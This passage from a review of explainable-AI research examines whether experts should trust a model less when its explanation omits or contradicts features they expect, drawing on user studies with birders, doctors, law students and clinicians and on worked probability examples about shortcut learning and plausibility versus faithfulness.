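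Both experts described where each region was and what was informative about it. Pazzani and colleagues had read radiology and ophthalmology journals and bird guides for several years without finding a heatmap used to explain an identification, except in articles about deep learning. They quote only these two interviews and leave a full analysis for later, so the interviews illustrate how experts explain but do not show how often experts explain this way.

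They also asked 21 expert birders how strongly they agreed with two statements about different kinds of explanation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Soltani and colleagues later put the same two statements to other birders to compare LIME with two modified versions of it. The table shows the median ratings.

| Study | Explanation | "Emphasizes the areas … important for identification" | "I would recommend using this" |
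|---|---|---|---|
| 21 birders | Labelled arrows | 7 | 6.5 |
| 21 birders | Grad-CAM heatmap | 3 | 2 |
| 26 birders | LIME heatmap | 4 | 3 |
| 26 birders | LIME averaged over 11 networks | 5.5 | 5 |
| 19 birders | LIME heatmap | 4.5 | 4 |
| 19 birders | LIME contrasting two species | 5 | 5 |

The labelled arrows resembled those in a bird guide, so birders unsurprisingly thought they pointed to the right places. The heatmaps showed what a network had used. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of format from that of content, and the ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

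In one experiment, 336 students who were not expert birdwatchers learned to distinguish three pairs of similar bird species by guessing and then seeing the right answer. One group also saw labelled arrows pointing to the distinguishing marks, another saw heatmaps that the researchers had drawn by hand to highlight the same marks, and a third saw no explanation. Students moved on to the next pair after getting 9 of their last 10 photographs right. The arrow group needed significantly fewer trials than the other two groups for every pair, while the heatmap group did no better than the group without explanations. Since the arrows and heatmaps pointed to the same places, the labels probably made much of the difference. However, the experiment tested how well people learned about birds, not whether they understood a model.

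Soltani and colleagues kept the heatmap format but tested two changes to what it showed. An averaged version combined LIME heatmaps from 11 networks, in the hope of showing marks that a single network might not use. A contrasting version subtracted the heatmap for a similar species from the heatmap for the most likely one. Each participant saw 24 photographs from five commonly confused pairs of species, once with ordinary LIME and once with a modified version. Birders significantly preferred both modified versions, but neither helped them identify more birds. Their accuracy was 90.1% with ordinary LIME and 91.3% with the averaged version in one study, and 84.9% with ordinary LIME and 86.0% with the contrasting version in the other.

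An averaged heatmap is a reasonable summary of what the 11 networks use if they all vote on the species. If only one of them makes the prediction, the average may highlight marks that this network does not use. Nobody asked the birders about the network, so their ratings cannot show whether this happens.

When a network uses only one of two field marks, Pazzani and colleagues would report both to users who care more about identifying the bird than about how the network works. Miller calls this kind of explanation a *justification*: it explains why a decision is good, but need not describe how the software reached it. Giving a birdwatcher a justification is sensible if it is clearly labeled as one. But Pazzani and colleagues also propose judging explanations by whether people can tell them apart from an expert's. An explanation that cited a feature experts use but the model ignored could do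 better on that test than an accurate one.

### Do experts describe their own reasoning?

Another problem with using experts' explanations as a standard is that they may not describe how the experts reach their conclusions. A birder may recognise a vireo at a glance and list its marks afterwards to help the listener. Norman distinguishes a person's actual mental model from a researcher's description of it, and says that finding out what models people have takes observation and experiments.

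According to Miller's review, people tend to explain something by citing lasting features of the thing itself, because these come to mind most easily. People asked why they find spiders scary are more likely to mention the legs than their parents' fear of spiders, even though people with a spider phobia are more likely to have relatives who also fear spiders. A forester might likewise mention the bark in front of her and leave out the location, even though she already knew from it which pines to expect.

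Experts can also know where to look and still reach the wrong conclusion. Soltani and colleagues give the example of the common goldeneye and Barrow's goldeneye, two ducks that differ in the shape of a white patch on the face. A birder may know that the patch distinguishes them but forget which species has a round patch and which has a crescent. The researchers therefore did not exclude people who named the wrong species, and leaving out the wrong answers would not have significantly changed the ratings.

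One could test the forester the same way as the model, by showing her photographs of whole trees with the bark covered and counting how often her answer changes. If it rarely changed, she would be expecting the model to use a trait she hardly needs herself. She could still be right that bark is informative, and a botany teacher would still have good reason to mention it. But the forester's expectation would be weaker evidence that competent identification has to depend on bark.

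### When the explanation does not match

Sevastjanova and El-Assady describe what can happen when a reader compares an explanation with her mental model. They wrote about language models because almost everyone has strong intuitions about language, but their scheme also works for trees.

| Explanation | Reader's response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful and expected | Keeps her mental model | Correct understanding |
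| Faithful but unexpected | Revises her mental model | Correct understanding |
| Faithful but unexpected | Refuses to revise it | Rationalisation |
| Unfaithful | Revises her mental model to fit | Rationalisation |
| Unfaithful | Remains sceptical | No understanding, but no direct harm |

*Rationalisation* here means inventing reasons for the model's behaviour that may be wrong. A forester who notices that a faithful explanation doesn't mention bark might decide that the software must be inferring the bark from the needles. Incomplete explanations are especially likely to lead to this because they leave gaps for the reader to fill. They can also produce partial understanding or have no effect, and Sevastjanova and El-Assady consider the outcome uncertain. Their position paper uses a thought experiment and includes no user study, so it does not show how often any of these responses occurs.

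The scheme needs to be clearer about which mental model the reader should revise. If the pine model ignores bark, the forester should correct her system mental model by dropping the belief that the software uses bark. She has no reason to change her domain mental model, because the zero is not evidence that bark is useless for identifying trees. A reader who confuses the two mental models may think she must either reject the explanation or give up what she knows. Jacovi and colleagues avoid this problem by focusing on the reader's picture of the AI. They consider an explanation successful if she ends up with a picture that further observations of the AI's behaviour do not contradict. Contradictions along the way are acceptable, since they can lead her to improve the picture.

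The scheme also does not account well for an unfaithful explanation that matches what the reader expected. If the software wrongly attributed the prediction mostly to bark, the forester, like the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, would have nothing to revise and no reason to be sceptical.

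## Whether unexpected explanations lower experts' trust

In the most direct experiment so far, doctors trusted an image model much less when its explanation highlighted the wrong part of an X-ray. Researchers have rarely studied omissions separately from other surprises, so it is less certain that experts also lose trust when an explanation only leaves out something they expected.

An explanation can leave out a feature that an expert expected or include one she did not expect. Highlighting the wrong region of a picture does both. If the software highlights the sky behind a pine instead of the bark, a forester may object more to the sky than to the missing bark.

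Studies also measure different things. *Stated trust* is what people report when someone asks how far they trust a model. *Reliance* is whether they follow its advice. (The birders who rated heatmaps gave neither, since they were judging the explanations and nobody asked them about the model.)

### Wrong regions on chest X-rays

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, compared 22 doctors with 22 computer-science students. Participants imagined an organisation had hired them to help decide which image models to recommend. In the main task, the models distinguished between the lung conditions lobar pneumonia and pneumothorax on chest X-rays. Doctors learn to do this at medical school, and the researchers gave the students no training in it.

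Participants labelled each of four X-rays themselves and then saw an explanation of a model's prediction, made up of a highlighted region and a faithfulness score between 0 and 1. The researchers had told them beforehand that the score was the share of slightly altered inputs for which a simple surrogate's output was the same as the model's or similar to it. The four explanations combined a very high or very low score, such as 0.95 or 0.05, with a right or wrong region. After each one, participants chose one of five answers, from rejecting the model (−2) to recommending it (+2).

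None of these models existed. Han and colleagues drew the regions themselves, made up the scores, and told participants that each picture came from a different model that was 97% accurate. The table shows how much each improvement in the explanation raised average trust.

| Improvement in the explanation | Doctors | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Right region instead of wrong, with a high score | 1.81 | 0.23 |
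| Right region instead of wrong, with a low score | 1.11 | 0 |
| High score instead of low, with the right region | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| High score instead of low, with a wrong region | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The region alone changed the doctors' ratings by up to 1.81 points on a scale spanning only four points, even though they believed every model was 97% accurate. Similarly, the nurses in Kellogg's story lost trust in a model despite its strong record.

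The first two results for doctors are the only significant ones in the table. Han and colleagues ran 36 tests and lowered their significance threshold to account for this. The paper prints the new threshold as 0.0001, but 0.05 divided by 36 is about 0.0014, which also fits the asterisks in its tables. The doctors' 0.82 has a p-value of 0.0026, so it narrowly misses the corrected threshold. We therefore can't conclude that doctors ignored the faithfulness score. They may have considered it when the region was right and stopped caring about it when the region was wrong.

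Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness. The students' X-ray results do not support this, since none of the four differences is significant. The support comes from a second task in which the doctors were the laypeople. The researchers taught the students, but not the doctors, to tell male monarch butterflies from females. A high faithfulness score raised the doctors' trust by 0.45 points when the explanation showed the right region and by 0.80 when it showed a wrong one, but only the second increase is significant. So one of the four comparisons that test the claim about laypeople clearly supports it.

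It is also unclear who counted as a layperson. According to the paper, the analysis kept only laypeople who had labelled all four pictures incorrectly. Someone guessing between two answers would do that one time in 16, yet the students' X-ray averages are consistent with including all 22 of them. Either the actual rule was looser, or the researchers counted answers such as "don't know" as incorrect.

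The pattern reversed on butterflies. The highlighted region made almost no difference to the doctors, while the newly taught students behaved like experts. The right region raised the students' trust by 1.5 points when the score was high and by 1.05 when it was low. In a third task, both groups learned to distinguish monarchs from viceroys, a similar species, and the right region raised trust by between 0.95 and 1.63 points. The doctors' reaction to the X-rays therefore seems to come from knowing the subject rather than from being doctors. One student who relied on the score for the lungs explained, "I didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct".

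However, these students had become experts by learning one or two distinguishing marks a few minutes earlier. The explanation either highlighted what they had just learned or missed it. An experienced forester knows many ways to recognise a pine and might be more willing to accept an explanation that uses a different one.

The paper's appendix also lists the same two t-statistics, 5.78 and 4.50, for the doctors' X-ray results and for one group's results in the third task, although the average differences were not the same. At least one pair is probably a copying error. The X-ray effects are large enough that the main result probably holds anyway, and the doctors' written comments are consistent with it. Several wrote that they had checked whether the model was using the relevant anatomy.

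Every implausible explanation in this experiment highlighted a clearly irrelevant region. The doctors may have objected to what the highlight covered, what it missed, or both, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these reactions.

### When leaving a feature out raises trust

Experts can also want a model to ignore a feature. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model for bail decisions should use to predict whether the defendant would flee or commit another crime if released. All had at least some familiarity with bail decisions, and 16 reported in-depth knowledge. All 47 said the model should not use race or gender. They most wanted it to use previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

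Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students most wanted. It was right for 83% of the defendants in a test set. The model was a set of if-then rules that people could read directly. They also produced three explanations of it, each another set of if-then rules. These explanations covered the whole model rather than single predictions, so they are limited evidence about local explanations.

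In the next stage, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, then answered yes or no to whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it. All three explanations matched the model's output in 97% to 99% of test cases, so they differed mainly in the features they mentioned. The table shows the share of students who said yes.

| | Two wanted features missing | Two wanted features shown |
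|---|---|---|
| Race and gender shown | 9.1% (the model's own rules) | 10% |
| Race and gender left out | 70% | 88% |

The model used race and gender, but when the explanations left them out, at least 70% of students trusted it, compared with about one in ten when the explanations included them. The explanations without race and gender still matched nearly all the model's outputs because other features in the data correlate with both. Most students who saw these explanations trusted the model even though Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

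Comparing the two columns is the closest this literature comes to testing whether omitting wanted features lowers trust. When race and gender were not shown, 88% trusted the model if the explanation included the two wanted features, and 70% if it did not. Kellogg would predict a difference in this direction. But the 41 students were split into four groups of about ten, so the gap amounts to roughly two people, and the paper reports no significance test. A study would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size.

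When race and gender were visible, adding the wanted features made almost no difference to trust. Trust may already have been too low for omitting them to reduce it further. The students' written reasons also suggest that race and gender mattered most to them.

The students' objection to race is moral, whereas a forester's objection to missing bark is about the model's competence. A student can believe that race helps predict the outcome and still think that a court must not use it. Both objections rest on expectations about which features a model should use, but people may hold the moral expectation more firmly.

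The remaining six law students could explore the model's behaviour for different groups of defendants instead of reading a single fixed explanation. Only one of them trusted the model, which is close to the result for students who saw the model's own rules. However, six people are too few to establish much.

### What people say and what they do

People who say they distrust a model may still copy its answers. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) measured both stated trust and reliance in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*. They recruited 327 people online, without requiring expertise, and 286 gave usable answers. Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again after seeing a model's answers.

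Each person saw one of three models, which were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The researchers made the last one by training the best model on reversed labels. The model's answers came with highlights on four words that had influenced it, highlights on four random words, or no highlights. The table shows average stated trust from a 19-item questionnaire.

| Model's accuracy | No highlights | Faithful highlights | Random highlights |
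|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The model's accuracy affected trust more than its explanations did. No explanation raised stated trust, and random highlights significantly lowered it for the model that was right 76% of the time. For the best model, even faithful highlights lowered trust. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expected human-like reasons and were disappointed because the model had learned statistical relations between words and labels. If so, this is close to Kellogg's complaint, because a correct account of the model made people trust it less. But participants saw only the words the software highlighted, so nobody knows whether they disliked those words or the absence of others they expected.

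Papenmeier and colleagues measured reliance by counting how often people switched from a correct answer to the model's wrong one. With the best model, people did this in 36% of possible cases when they saw faithful highlights, 17% when they saw random ones and 6% when they saw none. The group that saw no highlights reported the most trust, even though it switched to the model's wrong answers least often.

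These percentages are shaky. The best model made about one mistake in 15 tweets, so each person had at most one chance to follow a wrong prediction, and each group had only about 30 people. Papenmeier and colleagues call the results of this measure ambiguous. Even so, they are a good reason not to assume that a trust questionnaire predicts what people will do.

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) studied reliance on AI among people who knew more about the subject. They used a bird identification test to divide 136 participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Participants then identified 12 birds from photographs, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The advice was right for six birds and wrong for the other six, and the explanation was right for three birds in each group.

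Some participants were given a short description of the bird as the explanation, and others the three training photographs that the AI found most similar. An incorrect description contained a factual error, such as giving a cerulean warbler a grey head. An incorrect set of photographs included at least two that didn't show the species the AI had named. The experiment therefore tested unexpected evidence, not omissions.

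When people had started with a wrong answer and the AI's answer was right, they were more likely to switch to it if its explanation was also correct. This effect was stronger among non-experts, so a faulty explanation of good advice weakened the AI's influence more among people who knew less about birds. Han and colleagues' results might have suggested the opposite. Experts may have needed the explanation less because they could compare the suggested species with the photograph.

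Experts were also better at keeping a right answer when the AI's advice was wrong. They identified about 56% of the birds with the AI's help, compared with about 47% alone. Non-experts went from under 10% to about 45%, close to the AI's 50%, so they must have copied most of its answers. The paper also reports that the similar photographs affected whether people resisted wrong advice, but it is inconsistent about whether they helped or hurt.

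### Clinicians judge explanations of medical AI

Clinicians say they want explanations to make sense to them. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 study of acute care, reports that 79% of respondents agreed that understanding how an AI generates its outputs increases trust. Only 47% agreed that AI systems provide reliable and accurate insights. An emergency physician said that a black box "needs to at least make logical sense". The respondents were giving opinions about AI in general, not reacting to a particular explanation that failed to make sense.

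A heatmap does not show which quality of the skin mattered to an AI's diagnosis, so a doctor who finds something suspicious in the highlighted area may wrongly assume that the AI used it too. To remove this guesswork, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested an AI that explains its diagnoses in terms specific to dermatology. Its explanations agreed strongly with those of dermatologists, and dermatologists trusted it significantly more than an AI that gave no explanations.

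This result is consistent with plausible explanations raising trust, but the study compared having an explanation with having none. Testing whether the agreement made the difference would also require equally detailed explanations that dermatologists did not expect.

A 2025 follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 images. Their balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and harmless moles equal weight, was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than with a standard AI. When dermatologists disagreed with the system's diagnosis, their eyes stopped on more points, which the researchers took as a sign of greater mental effort. Doctors may look longer because they distrust the AI or because they are seriously considering its suggestion. The disagreements were also about the diagnosis, so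 this finding doesn't show how dermatologists react to an odd explanation of a diagnosis they accept.

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) measured stated trust and reliance separately and found that explanations had no significant effect on either. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images without AI, 65 with a model's estimates, and 65 with both estimates and explanations. The explanations compared parts of the scan with parts of scans from the model's training data, much as a clinician might say that a fetus looks like a 30-week one she has seen. The model used these comparisons to make its estimates, so the explanations were not post-hoc.

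| Measure | Estimates only | Estimates and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| "I distrust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Movement towards the model's estimate (0 = none, 1 = all the way) | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Average error in days | 15.7 | 14.3 |

The clinicians reported slightly less trust when they saw explanations but moved slightly closer to the model's estimates. With ten participants, either change could easily be due to chance, and the study could have missed a real effect. The clinicians' willingness to use such algorithms in their own practice fell significantly over the whole study, from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5, but they could have been reacting to the estimates as much as to the explanations.

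Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some clinicians lost trust because the explanations did not match how they estimate age by eye. Some comments fit this. One clinician said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and another noticed that the model worked differently from a clinician. But the researchers proposed this idea after seeing the results, and they did not vary how well the explanations matched. The task was also unfamiliar, since sonographers normally take measurements and are not trained to judge age by eye. The clinicians may therefore have had weaker expectations than a forester has about bark.

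Individual participants varied widely around the averages. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% when explanations were added, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Neither age nor clinical experience predicted who would benefit. Ooge and Verbert (2021), in *Trust in Prediction Models*, saw similar variation in a pilot study of four agricultural specialists exploring food price forecasts. When the forecasts for two related countries diverged, two of the specialists lost much of their trust, while the other two found reasons for the divergence, such as events in one of the countries. This study involved surprising predictions rather than surprising explanations, but an expert can excuse an odd explanation in the same way.

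### An alert that leaves out the vital sign

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) comes closer to Kellogg's story about nurses. It reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. They discussed a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, whether a patient will set off a hospital's early-warning system. For each patient, the prototype showed two lists of the three factors that had contributed most to the prediction, each produced by a different post-hoc explanation method.

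For one patient, the vital sign that triggered the alarm topped the first list but was missing from the second. For another patient, both lists included the vital sign but ranked it differently. The predictions were correct for both patients.

The clinicians mostly didn't mind the differences as long as the alert was accurate. They would examine the patient anyway, and several pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same decision. Six of the 14 said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". But 12 of the 14 also said they would trust a system more if it agreed with their own mental model.

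The two attitudes are compatible. Clinicians may prefer explanations that match their thinking and still accept a useful alert whose explanation doesn't. The interviewees expected to lose trust in a system that made repeated mistakes, which suggests that one odd explanation matters less than a pattern of them.

This reaction is milder than the one Kellogg describes, perhaps because of the setting. Rahman's clinicians were looking at cases in which the alert had been right. A nurse at a bedside does not yet know whether an alert is right, and she may have little besides the explanation to judge it by. She also only has to check on the patient in response to an alert. One doctor trusted such a system to decide which patients he should see first, but not to choose drugs or doses. An omission might matter more to clinicians if they had to act on the prediction directly.

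Rahman's example is the clearest case of an expected feature missing from a local explanation, but it is not an experiment on trust. Every clinician saw both lists, so the second method's omission was easy to spot. Other factors replaced the missing vital sign, and a clinician could object to those rather than to the omission. What the clinicians said in interviews may also differ from how they would act on a busy ward.

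Short lists can also make experts doubt an explanation. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands about several kinds of explanation, including a bar chart of SHAP values. They conclude that the simplicity people praise in such scores can also make them hard to believe. A doctor who considers a patient's condition complicated may doubt any explanation that cites only a few factors, even if all of them are relevant.

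More trust is not always better. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found 11 studies in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, and lists agreement with clinical reasoning among the factors that helped. But three of those studies also found problems such as over-reliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

### How to test an omission by itself

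None of these studies isolates the effect of leaving an expected feature out of a local explanation. A suitable experiment would show two groups of foresters the same tree, label and record of the model's accuracy. One group would read that the model relied on needle length, needle number and bark. The other would read the same list with bark replaced by another trait that foresters consider relevant, such as cones. Both lists would be equally long, and neither would contain anything odd.

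The researchers would also need to ask the foresters afterwards whether they had noticed that bark was missing, since many experts may overlook an omission unless, like Kellogg, they are already looking for the feature. A third group could see the second group's list with an added line giving bark a weight of zero. If trust fell only in the third group, the foresters would be reacting to an explicit statement that the model ignores bark. Most explanation software omits such statements when it shows only the top few features.

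## Whether a missing feature should lower trust

An expert who trusts a model less because its explanation leaves out bark may be overreacting, or she may have noticed a real problem. Her trust is *warranted* if she relies on the model as much as its actual reliability in the case at hand justifies. The omission should therefore lower her trust only if it tells her something about that reliability. Her reasoning probably goes like this:

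1. The explanation gives bark no weight.
2. So the model gave bark no weight for this tree.
3. So the model does not use bark.
4. Identifying the tree requires bark.
5. So the model will fail where bark matters, and she should trust it less.

She can check the first three steps by querying the model, but not the last two, which are about trees and forests.

### From the explanation to the model

The first step can fail if the forester assumes that a feature missing from a shortened chart has a value of zero. The forester can check this in the full list of numbers.

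The second step assumes that the explanation is faithful. According to earlier work discussed in *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey on explaining language models, a surprising explanation means either that the model handles information badly or that the explanation method has failed. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, adds that nobody can tell which by looking at the explanation. The best test is to swap the bark and see whether the output changes.

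A weaker reply is that even if the explanation method is at fault, the forester can no longer count on the explanations to help her catch the model's mistakes. She therefore has reason to rely less on the model wherever she has no other way to check it. Bove and colleagues want developers to test an explanation's faithfulness before they assess anything else about it, partly because developers can run this test without involving users.

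The third step generalizes from one tree to all trees. This fails for the altered pine model, which uses bark only when the needles are single. Swapping the bark on many trees mostly solves this problem.

But the forester may not need the third step if she only has to decide whether to accept this one label, because she can look at the bark herself. Suppose that when the model labels a tree like this one loblolly, it is right 90% of the time, so the odds that the label is correct are 9 to 1. Suppose also that, among the trees it labels this way, 80% of the real loblollies have cleaved bark but only 20% of the mislabeled trees do. Finding cleaved bark would raise the odds to 36 to 1, or about 97%, and finding smooth bark would lower them to 2.25 to 1, or about 69%.

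If the model had already used the bark, she could not count it again as new evidence. An omission can therefore be useful to an expert who checks the missing feature herself, because her observation adds evidence the model did not have. The omission should worry her more if the bark contradicts the label or if nobody will check it.

### From bark to failure

Checking the bark can be a safeguard even when the needles are enough to identify the tree. A forester who looks at both will notice if they disagree, perhaps because she has picked up needles from a neighbouring tree. A model that uses only needles will label the tree from the wrong ones without any sign of trouble. This is a reply to the obvious objection to the fourth step, that the model can do without bark if the needles already identify the tree. It doesn't show that bark is necessary, but the fifth step only requires bark to be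 useful in some situations.

A more serious objection to the fifth step is that measured accuracy already reflects any mistakes the model makes because it ignores bark. If the model labelled 97 of 100 test trees correctly, any such mistakes are among the other three. Someone who trusts it less than 97% because it ignores bark is counting those mistakes twice.

This is right if the test trees resemble the trees on which people will use the model. Suppose they don't. The testers could reach the needles of every tree, but in the forest 40% of the trees have their needles high in the crown, where a person on the ground can see only the trunk. She has to guess the needle traits, and the model labels only 60% of these trees correctly. Its accuracy in the forest is then

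0.6 × 97% + 0.4 × 60% = 82%

A second model could also score 97% in the test but use bark when the needles are out of sight. If it got 80% of those trees right, its accuracy in the forest would be 90%. The test would not have revealed any difference between the two models.

Similarly, a model trained to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays can learn to recognise the chest drain, a tube doctors insert as treatment, instead of the collapsed lung. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that, on two collections of X-rays, performance fell when the researchers excluded images with drains. This is a serious weakness because patients with drains have usually been diagnosed already, so the model would be most useful for patients without drains.

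Such examples show that a test score may not carry over to actual use, but they don't show that using bark would fix the problem. A model that ignores bark is also unaffected by anything that makes bark misleading, such as scorching in a forest fire. The forester has a good case against the model if she can name a realistic situation where the features it uses will be missing or misleading but the bark won't be, such as when a tree's needles are all high in the crown. If she can't, the model's test results are better evidence of whether to trust it than her surprise that it ignores bark.

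### How far an omission should change a belief

A model is *flawed* here if it will do much worse in use than in its tests, and *sound* otherwise. Suppose 10% of models are flawed, and explanations omit an expected feature for 60% of the flawed models and 30% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 models, 100 are flawed and 900 are sound. The omission occurs for 60 of the flawed models and 270 of the sound ones, so the chance that a model with the omission is flawed is 60 out of 330, or 18%.

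Suppose features are often redundant, so that the feature is missing for 55% of the sound models. The chance of a flaw is then 60 out of 555, or 11%, which is hardly more than before the forester saw the explanation. The table shows two more variations.

| Assumption | Flawed before | Omission if flawed | Omission if sound | Flawed if feature missing | Flawed if feature shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
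| First example | 10% | 60% | 30% | 18% | 6% |
| Features often redundant | 10% | 60% | 55% | 11% | 9% |
| First example, but the method hides half of the features it should show | 10% | 80% | 65% | 12% | 6% |
| First example, but the model has an excellent record | 1% | 60% | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |

How much a missing feature should lower trust depends on how much more common omissions are in flawed models than in sound ones. In the first example they are twice as common, which doubles the odds of a flaw. An unreliable explanation method weakens the evidence because it produces omissions in both groups. The last column shows that if a missing feature lowers trust, finding the feature in the explanation must raise it, though perhaps only slightly.

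The last row is relevant to Kellogg's nurses, who lost trust in a model with a strong record. If 1% of models with such a record are flawed, an omission would have to be 99 times as common in flawed models as in sound ones to raise the chance of a flaw to 50%.

Readers can also easily count the same evidence several times. A model that ignores bark will probably do so for every tree, whether it is sound or flawed, so if bark is missing from the explanations of ten trees, the later omissions add little to the first. Doubling the odds of a flaw for each of the ten would make a flaw 99% likely, which is more than the evidence supports.

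All of these numbers are invented. To measure the real ones, researchers would need many models with known faults and experts willing to say which explanations lacked something they expected. Even so, the calculation suggests that an 18% chance of a flaw is a good reason to spend an afternoon testing the model on trees whose needles are out of sight, but a weak reason on its own to abandon the model.

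### Surprises that exposed faults, and surprises that did not

In the 1990s, researchers used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model learned that asthma lowers the risk, although doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have denied patients with asthma the care that had kept earlier ones alive.

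The pattern would also have appeared in test records from the same hospitals, so measuring accuracy would not have revealed the danger. The researchers found it without a black-box explanation because the model consisted of rules that people could read. The fault lay in a feature the model used. If the model had ignored asthma, it would probably have been safer, though the same doctors might have objected to the omission.

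The second case involves systems that reportedly detected COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that these systems relied on confounding factors, such as the patient's position in the picture, that were correlated with the diagnosis in the data but were not signs of the disease. The systems failed on X-rays from new hospitals.

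DeGrave and colleagues used post-hoc explanations, including heatmaps that relied on gradients and so needed access to the networks' internals. *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (2020) notes that they also used generative adversarial networks, which can produce realistic altered images. Anyone with black-box access can submit an altered image to a model and observe the output, so part of this investigation was possible without seeing the networks' internals.

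Features that surprise experts can also be informative. In 2011, C-Path learned to predict the survival of breast cancer patients from microscope images. Pathologists grade these tumours mainly by the cancer cells, but C-Path found that features of the surrounding connective tissue were strongly related to survival. The software measured its features in every image, and its statistical model was simple enough for the researchers to see which ones counted, so they did not need a black-box explanation either.

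In the fourth case, doctors grade arthritis in knee X-rays on a standard scale, but some groups of patients, including Black patients, report more pain than others with the same grade. In 2021, researchers trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from the X-rays. Its predictions accounted for much more of this difference than the standard grades did, so the X-rays contained signs of pain that the scale misses. The researchers showed this by comparing the predictions with patients' reports, without relying on a black-box explanation.

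So none of the four discoveries rested on black-box explanations alone. The best-known example of a black-box explanation exposing a fault comes from LIME's inventors, Ribeiro and colleagues, and *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) retells it. A model was good at distinguishing wolves from huskies, but LIME showed that it relied on the snow in the background. Ribeiro and colleagues had trained the model badly on purpose, so the example shows that LIME can reveal such a fault but not how often it finds faults that nobody planted.

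An expert who lowered her trust every time a model departed from accepted practice would have been right about the asthma and COVID-19 models but wrong about the breast tumour and knee models. She could not have told from the explanations which cases were which. To find out, researchers had to learn how hospitals had treated patients with asthma, test the COVID-19 systems elsewhere, and check the other two models against patients' survival and pain. People retell these cases because they are striking, so the cases do not show how often a surprise turns out to be a fault. In each one, the surprise was mainly about something the model used, so they are better evidence about odd features than about missing ones.

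Bove and colleagues argue that an explanation that contradicts an expert's knowledge is not necessarily a failure, since it can help developers repair a model or lead to a discovery. But they cite work on insurance fraud and environmental research in which such explanations led people to doubt accurate predictions.

### Plausibility as a standard for explanations

If a surprising explanation can be correct, agreement with experts is a questionable way to judge explanation methods, though a common one. Researchers typically ask people to mark the important words or image regions, then measure how much the explanation overlaps with them, so an explanation that leaves out bark scores lower. This kind of agreement is called plausibility. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) cites a review of papers that proposed new explanation methods.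 Of the 181 papers that included a quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, the most of any criterion.

*Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defends the practice by calling plausibility a necessary condition for every purpose of explanation. The asthma case is a counterexample, since the researchers valued the rule because doctors found it implausible. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a framework for evaluating explanations, lists plausibility only as one desirable property among others, because people accept and interpret explanations more easily when these fit their expectations.

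Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use people's answers about which features matter. An explanation method must also explain wrong predictions, and people's answers describe what the model should have done. Their later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. The reader wants to understand how the model reached its decision, but a method designed for plausibility is meant to persuade her that the decision is correct.

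Jin and colleagues compare an explanation method to a telescope, which astronomers judge by whether it shows what is in the sky rather than what they expected to see. They point out that if developers keep the same model but choose the method that produces the most plausible explanations, the model's wrong predictions will tend to look more convincing too. In their earlier work on two medical imaging tasks, explanations of correct and incorrect predictions did not differ significantly in plausibility. But another of their studies, on grading brain tumours, found a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the quality of the model's decisions.

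They also prove that if an explanation's plausibility is unrelated to whether the AI is right, a person who uses plausibility to decide when to accept the AI's answers cannot be more accurate than the better of the two working alone. Suppose the AI identifies 90% of trees correctly, the forester identifies 80%, and their mistakes are independent. If she accepts half of the AI's answers regardless of whether they are right, and uses her own judgement for the rest, together they get 85%. If plausible explanations usually accompany right answers, so that she accepts 95% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, they get about 94%.

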